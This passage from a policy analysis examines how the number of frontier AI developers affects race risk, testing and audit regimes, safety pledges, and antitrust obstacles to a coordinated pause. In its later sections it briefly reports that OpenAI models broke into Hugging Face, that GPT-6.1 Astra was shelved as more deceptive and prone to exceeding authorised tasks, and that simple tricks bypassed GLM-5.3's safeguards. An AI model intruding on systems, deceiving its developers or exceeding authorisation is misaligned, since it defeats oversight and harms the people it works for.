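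Some experimental evidence suggests that followers behave less safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development during a race, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. An experimental game is very different from a company's boardroom, but the finding is a reason not to ignore followers. A careless follower may put little pressure on the leader and still release a model capable of serious harm.

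### Whether more rivals make each one more careful

Extra competitors also make any one of them less likely to win, which can weaken the temptation to take risks. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case. Each player chooses how far to loosen its restrictions, x, and wins with a probability proportional to x^α, so a high α means that a small advantage is often decisive. Disaster strikes if the highest x exceeds an unknown limit. Let π be the value of winning to the player that wants it most, relative to the loss from a disaster. In Polborn's worked example, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

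1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

With α = 30 and π = 0.1, this is 42% for 2 players, 32% for 5, 12% for 20 and 3% for 100. A player that takes slightly more risk raises its chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N². This gain shrinks as N grows, while the player's own loss from a disaster stays almost the same.

Two features of the model make this less reassuring. It is always also an equilibrium for every developer to be as reckless as possible, because a developer that holds back alone becomes less likely to win without making anyone safer. The most reckless developer also determines the risk for everyone. If 15 newcomers join five developers and one newcomer values winning four times as much as anyone did before, the risk with 20 developers is 36%, slightly more than with five.

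Polborn later co-wrote a model that reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

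Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that the effect of adding labs depends heavily on how their risks add up. Labs in the model choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. If the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, two labs devote 11% each, three devote 50% and four devote the maximum of 95%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These levels mean little because Gan fits the model to the 75% figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The increase comes from the model itself, because when there are more labs, each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take customers from.

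If each lab instead adds a danger of its own, the incentive to race for the prize is strongest with three labs and then weakens. This incentive can be measured by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts the delay. Extending Gan's formula gives a required reduction of 7.5 percentage points of cumulative hazard with 5 labs, 3.5 with 20 and 1.4 with 100. Each lab would race much less hard, as in Polborn's model. But more labs would be adding danger, and total risk rises with the number of labs in every case that Gan calculates, up to five labs. A rough estimate from those results puts total risk above 95% with 20 labs.

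The effect of adding developers depends on whether they run separate risks or share one. Polborn's model has a single unknown limit, so 100 developers just below it are as safe as one. This fits a danger that appears at a certain level of capability, whoever builds the system. For theft and misuse, adding up the risks from each developer seems more accurate, even if each is a little more careful, because a thief needs only one developer with poor security and every new developer is another target.

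Similarity between developers can also make a race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are closely correlated, though firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. Shared methods therefore reduce the risk from independent mistakes but may increase the pressure to deploy first.

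Most of these models assume a large prize for the winner. An article in Lawfare disputes this, arguing that knowledge leaks and that an AI race has no finish line. Gan models the extreme case where every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, followers are months behind, so the leaders still have a smaller but valuable prize. Leaks weaken the reason to race, but they also increase the number of developers that could release something dangerous.

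## Rules that test or audit each developer

Examining more frontier developers costs more, and how much more depends on which companies a rule covers and how much work each examination takes. Some rules require developers to test their own models and publish the results, while others have a government agency or an outside body do the testing.

### Whom the current rules cover

Early proposals would have required licences. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a similar body that September. At the time, OpenAI was alone in the lead, so an agency could plausibly have examined every company that needed a licence. Congress passed neither proposal. President Biden's executive order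 of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting duties instead, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information or examine the model, but the developer doesn't need a licence or the Commission's approval before release. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

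Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that adds 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 3 × 10^25 adds about 3%, so it doesn't take on those duties. This threshold keeps thousands of small firms off the Commission's list, but a modification that uses little compute can still matter. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which has much stronger hacking abilities, without a new pretraining run.

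In California, every developer above the 10^26 FLOP threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with over $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their own risk assessments. Neither California's law nor New York's requires the state to test models, so most of the work added by each new developer falls on that developer. These laws may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

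Federal testing is voluntary. On 5 May 2026, CAISI agreed with several leading developers that it could test their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", who get them early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.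 The order explicitly creates no compulsory licence.

Officials had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but have kept it secret. A nonprofit sued for the documents, but the administration declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Public accounts of the framework's contents come from unnamed people familiar with the policy. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. That probably means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt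 lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open-weight models are exempt.

Three developers are easy to review, but the framework covers so few because it leaves out models that anyone can download. GLM-5.3, which matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within months, is excluded both because it is open and because it is Chinese. The government can still test an open model after release without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then nobody can recall the weights.

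### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee a standards body, and industry would mostly pay for it. The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored high enough would become a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Unlike the August framework, this could apply to open models and to models from any country, though models below the benchmark thresholds would be exempt.

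The plan borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes FINRA as a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a stronger plan, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026): a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, which would have the power from its first day to block a release. Both plans target a small class of the most powerful models.

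The plan for federal oversight then failed. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed a report that the three would go ahead without the government because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, but its enforcement powers are still unclear. Because the three competitors are designing it for themselves, it may suit the next 17 developers badly.

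| Rule or proposal | What brings a developer in | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer, though the Commission may also examine it |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer |
| US framework of August 2026 | A classified hacking benchmark, reportedly for closed US models only | The government, if the developer volunteers |
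| Hassabis proposal | Benchmarks that the standards body updates | The standards body, with federal agencies and outside auditors |

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning's forecast is the most careful attempt to estimate how many models will pass the compute thresholds. It has four steps:

1. They project all the compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from an analysis of chip supply and investment, and 6.3-fold, the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023.
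2. They assign 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assume that the year's largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divide the compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest got 90% of it.

They ran this 1,000 times with different random values. The table gives the median of the results and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of them.

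| Models covered | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is only moderately reassuring, because they had fitted the method to the same years.

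The number of models above a fixed threshold rises steeply, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run barely changes. A short calculation shows why. In Kumar and Manning's data, models ten times as large get about ten times as much compute in total. That is what happens if the year's training compute, C, is spread evenly over all model sizes up to the largest, L. Models with sizes between m and m + dm then share C·dm/L of compute, so there are C·dm/(L·m) of them. Adding these up from L/10 to L gives

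number of models = (C/L) × ln 10 ≈ 2.3/s,

where s = L/C is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. The typical share in their forecast is 16%, which gives 15 models, the same as their simulations. The formula gives 5 models for 2020, 15 for 2022 and 6 for 2023, and their database has 7, 16 and 11, so it is roughly right and a little low.

Total compute affects the number of models covered only through s, the largest run's share of that compute, so growth alone doesn't make a relative threshold cover more models. But s also measures how concentrated the industry is. The rule covers about five models a year if the largest run takes half of the compute, and 46 if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning draw s from the same distribution for every year from 2025 to 2028, so their count stays stable because they assume that concentration won't change. **A relative threshold keeps the regulator's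 list short only if few companies make runs near the largest size**, and it is uncertain whether that will be the case.

All of these figures are counts of models, not developers. In spring 2025, 12 developers had made the about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP. The totals are cumulative, so a model stays in them after its developer withdraws it. The median forecast is that 48 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP during 2028, which could mean 16 developers releasing three each or 48 releasing one each. The number covered by the EU's rule may be lower, because the Act applies only to models that developers offer in Europe.

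### How much work reviewing takes

Suppose that each developer releases three models a year and that ten reviewers each spend 30 working days on every model. That comes to 900 working days per developer, or four person-years if a reviewer works 225 days a year. Six developers would need about 24 person-years of review a year, and the 47 that the OECD counted on cloud price lists would need about 188.

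An agency needs more reviewers than these averages imply, because releases don't arrive evenly and developers won't want to wait for a free team. If releases arrive at random, the number of reviews in progress follows a Poisson distribution, which can be used to calculate how many ten-person teams are enough 99% of the time.

| Developers | Person-years of review | Average reviews in progress | Teams needed | Reviewers in those teams |
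|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 8 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 400 | 40 | 55 | 550 |

With 20 times as many developers, the agency needs only about nine times as many reviewers, because some developers' busy periods partly offset others' quiet ones. In practice it would need more reviewers than that, since companies often time their releases to respond to a competitor's, which makes their busy periods overlap.

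If each reviewer costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the teams would cost $18 million a year for 5 developers, $45 million for 20 and $165 million for 100. CAISI, now renamed, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On these assumptions, the American centre could pay for three teams, too few even for five developers at busy times. The British one could cover 20 developers but not 100. The American centre has also had no permanent director for months.

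Reviewing 100 developers would cost less than 2% of what Anthropic paid for computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so industry funding, as in the Hassabis plan, could solve the budget problem. Finding 550 people who can test a model for dangerous biological or hacking abilities would be much harder, because the developers want to hire the same people.

### Assessors inside the companies

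Testing a finished model reveals little about how its developer trained it or uses it internally. Two leading developers have therefore begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

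At six assessors per developer, this takes 30 people for 5 developers, 120 for 20 and 600 for 100. Getting assessors enough access may be harder than finding enough of them. They need to see unreleased models, internal records and the results of failed experiments, and they need the developer's staff to answer questions frankly. A company will allow this only if it trusts them with secrets that its competitors would pay for, and METR already works inside two competing companies. Z.ai and Moonshot seem unlikely to give an American nonprofit the same access. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

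American bank regulators supervise more than 4,000 banks by keeping resident examiners only at the largest and visiting most of the others every 12 to 18 months. A similar division would suit AI if most of the danger came from the leading developers, but it would work badly if a follower's open model were as dangerous as last year's best closed one. Most estimates of the lag between open and closed models are shorter than a year, so a follower could reach that level between visits.

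### Ways to reduce the load

Relative thresholds reduce the number of reviews most directly. Under the median forecast for 2028, reviewing every new model above 10^25 FLOP would take 64 person-years, while reviewing only those within a factor of ten of the largest training run would take 20. But Kumar and Manning point out that the choice of threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or its size relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer after somebody else has trained a larger one. Relative thresholds therefore suit rules about new and unknown capabilities but fail for capabilities already known to be dangerous.

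The Hassabis plan has the same problem, though less obviously. If the standards body raised its benchmark thresholds as the best models improved, the number of Frontier Labs could stay small, but the body would stop reviewing models that it had considered dangerous a year before. If it kept the thresholds fixed at a dangerous level, followers would reach them within months and the number of Frontier Labs would keep growing.

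Regulators could instead set thresholds for firms. California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a threshold based on a company's spending on AI research, with $1 billion a year as one possible level. That would cover the laboratory with no revenue but would probably miss Z.ai, which spent $216 million on research compute in about a year before it released one of the most capable hacking models in the world. Spending predicts which developers will reach a capability first much better than it predicts which will have it six months later.

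Risk-based sampling means giving every model a quick test and fully reviewing only the ones it flags. Suppose 100 developers release 300 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and the quick test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then examine 38 models instead of 300, which takes about 51 person-years instead of 400, but one dangerous model gets through. Tax authorities can accept such a miss because they can collect the money later, with a penalty. A developer can also withdraw a closed model later, but not one whose weights are public, so open models would need a stricter quick test. The test also has to stay secret, or developers could train their models to look harmless on it.

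With accredited private auditors, auditing capacity could grow with the number of developers, because each developer would pay for its own audits. But few qualified auditors exist so far. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most powerful models should use outside evaluators unless they have searched and found none with the right qualifications.

A more basic worry is that auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, with factories that had to pay for pollution audits. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted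 less. An AI standards body could copy all three measures, but AI audits are much harder to check than smoke readings because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about what a model can do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments instead of the NSA. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. The research centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers. Their results would be more trustworthy, but there are few such centres, so the proposal would work better for 5 or 20 developers than for 100.

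FINRA, an industry-funded body, oversees more than 3,000 firms with roughly 4,000 staff. That is little more than one employee per firm, compared with four person-years of review per AI developer in the example above. FINRA can oversee so many because it mostly checks whether brokers have followed settled rules, and it examines riskier firms more often. AI evaluators are still working out what to test for. Overseeing 100 developers would be manageable if evaluators agree on standard tests and automate them, but even 20 would strain the supply of experts if every new model needs original research to evaluate.

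### Whether compliance costs keep newcomers out

Part of the cost of reviews and audits is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small firms and could reduce the number of developers to review. In the free-entry model, the number of firms is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost. If competing costs $1 billion and compliance adds $10 million, the number of firms falls by only 0.5%. If a firm can enter for $20 million by adapting an open model, the same $10 million reduces the number by 18%. Compliance costs should therefore have little effect on the number of leading developers but considerably reduce the number of small firms behind them.

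Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence of how large the second effect can be. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and new apps appeared at half the previous rate. Most apps are very cheap to make, so this is close to a worst case. The finding supports exempting small firms from the most expensive duties, as California does.

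Secrecy also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish its AI review framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had shown it to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A newcomer with a closed model can ask the government whether it is covered, but it can't plan its testing or release date around rules it hasn't read.

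Delay has the opposite effect when a rule exempts followers. Kimi K3 came out 95 days after the closed model it matched on Raschka's measure. If a 30-day review had held back that closed model but not Kimi K3, the gap would have been 65 days. The gap would have shrunk less if Moonshot had been waiting to learn from the closed model's public release. A review that covers only the leaders may therefore shorten their lead by about a third and leave them less time to spend on safety.

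## Pledges and agreements to slow down

A developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by its rivals, whereas it can pass an audit whatever they do. AI companies have signed several safety pledges since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of four leading American laboratories said publicly that development should be slower. So far, no pledge commits its signatories to a common limit on the pace of development.

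### The White House accord and earlier pledges

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch with President Trump, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that each developer of frontier models should set up:

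1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

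The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that it has no penalties or timeline. The six companies already followed several of its recommendations, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

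Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which make the leading open-weight models, did not sign. Neither did Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model two months later. Stan reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch. Meta, which publishes some weights, signed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft.

Earlier pledges had more signatories. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing and security. Only four of these seven companies signed the 2026 accord. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from six countries promised to publish safety policies with limits on acceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits, a stronger commitment than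 any in the 2026 accord.

| Pledge | Companies | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, rising to 16 within a year | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Zhipu (now Z.ai), later MiniMax and 01.AI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | None |

Even when many companies sign a pledge, some may not act on it. By METR's count in 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety policy, and none of the 12 was Chinese. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had organised. So Chinese developers' absence from an American president's accord is weak evidence about what they would accept in an international one.

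### Why employees asked for a way to pace the whole frontier

Two months before the accord, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of the most advanced automated AI research. Within a day or so, the number of signatories had passed 1,200, according to Fortune (2026). They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines.

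As Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the statement's signatories wanted the government to make sure that slowing down would be an option later. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

Their argument starts from the leading companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. If models do most of the work of building better models, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society might then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compares the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

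The proposal assumes that there is one frontier and that holding back the developers at the front holds back everyone. This is partly right. Automating research probably takes the best models and a lot of compute, so the leaders are likely to do it first. Followers also learn from the leaders' ideas and outputs. If the leaders stopped, the followers would catch up but would then have to make their own discoveries to go further.

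The assumption becomes less reasonable the longer a pause lasts. If the leaders stopped and the cost of reaching their level kept falling fourfold a year, as in the earlier estimates of training costs, a developer could reach that level with half of what the leaders spent after six months, a quarter after a year and a sixteenth after two years. Distillation would reduce the necessary budget further. A pause of a few months might therefore need the agreement of only three or four companies, while a two-year pause would need that of every developer with at least a sixteenth of a leader's budget.

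On 12 September, Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Within nine hours, all four of the biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Under Amodei's plan, the leading companies would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

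By November, Amodei was referring to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A deal among four companies can achieve less as that number grows.

### Whether a freeze would entrench the leaders

Critics think that a slowdown would help the companies proposing it. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing it, and that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's safety proposals to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval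 process for generic ones.

Amodei replies that the effect depends on what the rules contain. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". A related defence is that only frontier AI poses new risks, so smaller companies can carry on as before.

If the leaders alone slow down, the critics are probably wrong about who benefits. On harder tests, the best open models are 6 to 10 months behind the leaders. If the leaders halved their pace and the followers kept theirs, the followers would catch up in 12 to 20 months. The leaders would save money on research, but cheaper rivals could match more of what they offer. In Sutton's model, escalating spending on quality keeps the number of firms low, so an agreement to stop escalating should leave room for more of them.

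The critics have a better case against a ceiling that applies to everyone. A newcomer could reach the ceiling but never overtake the leaders, who would keep the customers and reputation they had when it came into force. OpenAI overtook Google, and Anthropic later caught up with OpenAI, by building better models, which a permanent ceiling would prevent. Entrenchment is even more likely if developers need costly approval to publish weights, which is closer to the Washington Examiner's complaint.

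The defence that only the frontier poses new risks is right about capabilities that nobody has yet, but it fails once a dangerous capability exists, because followers reach it too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced it. An agreement among the leaders to stop at that level would have prevented more dangerous models, but it would not have kept followers from reaching the same level. A freeze therefore needs either to be short or to include the followers, and including them strengthens the objection about entrenchment.

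### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several companies' safety policies already depend on what other developers do. In an early example, its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. This promise makes sense with two or three serious projects, but it is much harder to apply if ten companies are equally close.

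More recent clauses let a company relax its safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. The reasoning is that a safeguard does little good if a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's model.

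The least careful developer can trigger such a clause, so the clause becomes more likely to apply as the number of developers grows. Z.ai may already have triggered OpenAI's clause for hacking, because simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time in Anthropic's tests. That depends partly on whether OpenAI counts Z.ai as a frontier developer.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay if it had a significant lead and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.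 More close rivals would make such a lead rarer. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited the change in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The company wants several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. It also thinks a pause by one company would change who leads without giving society a way to decide what to do next.

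Individual companies do sometimes pause, however. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI had stopped its model training after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

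OpenAI did not need an agreement to pause, and the pause was short, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Pausing also suited OpenAI commercially, because few businesses want to buy a model that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised. The decision is therefore only modest evidence that a company would shelve a reliable model that was dangerous if misused. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the general public is better evidence. Neither case shows that a company would stay paused for a year while its rivals gained on it.

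### When competition law forbids an agreement

In the United States, antitrust law may forbid rivals to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

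The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment:

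| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weakly |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Medium, because one company's failure still stops the others | Better |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Best |

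Commitments, notification, inspection and penalties make a pause work, but they are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is so large and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

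On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and are seeking damages and a court order. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some discussions between the companies would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

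*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. They may find it hard to prove an agreement, because the leaders of three rival companies can publicly endorse Amodei's essay without promising him or each other anything. But the case shows that even talk of a joint slowdown can quickly lead to a lawsuit.

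AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the competition-law experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several wanted guidance from the agencies instead, such as a letter stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would reassure companies about sharing safety research, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing over a pause.

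Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a specified level of capability would mostly solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The law would also bind companies that never wanted to join an agreement. An exemption from Congress wouldn't be enough to protect a worldwide pause, because the European Union has a similar ban on agreements between competitors.

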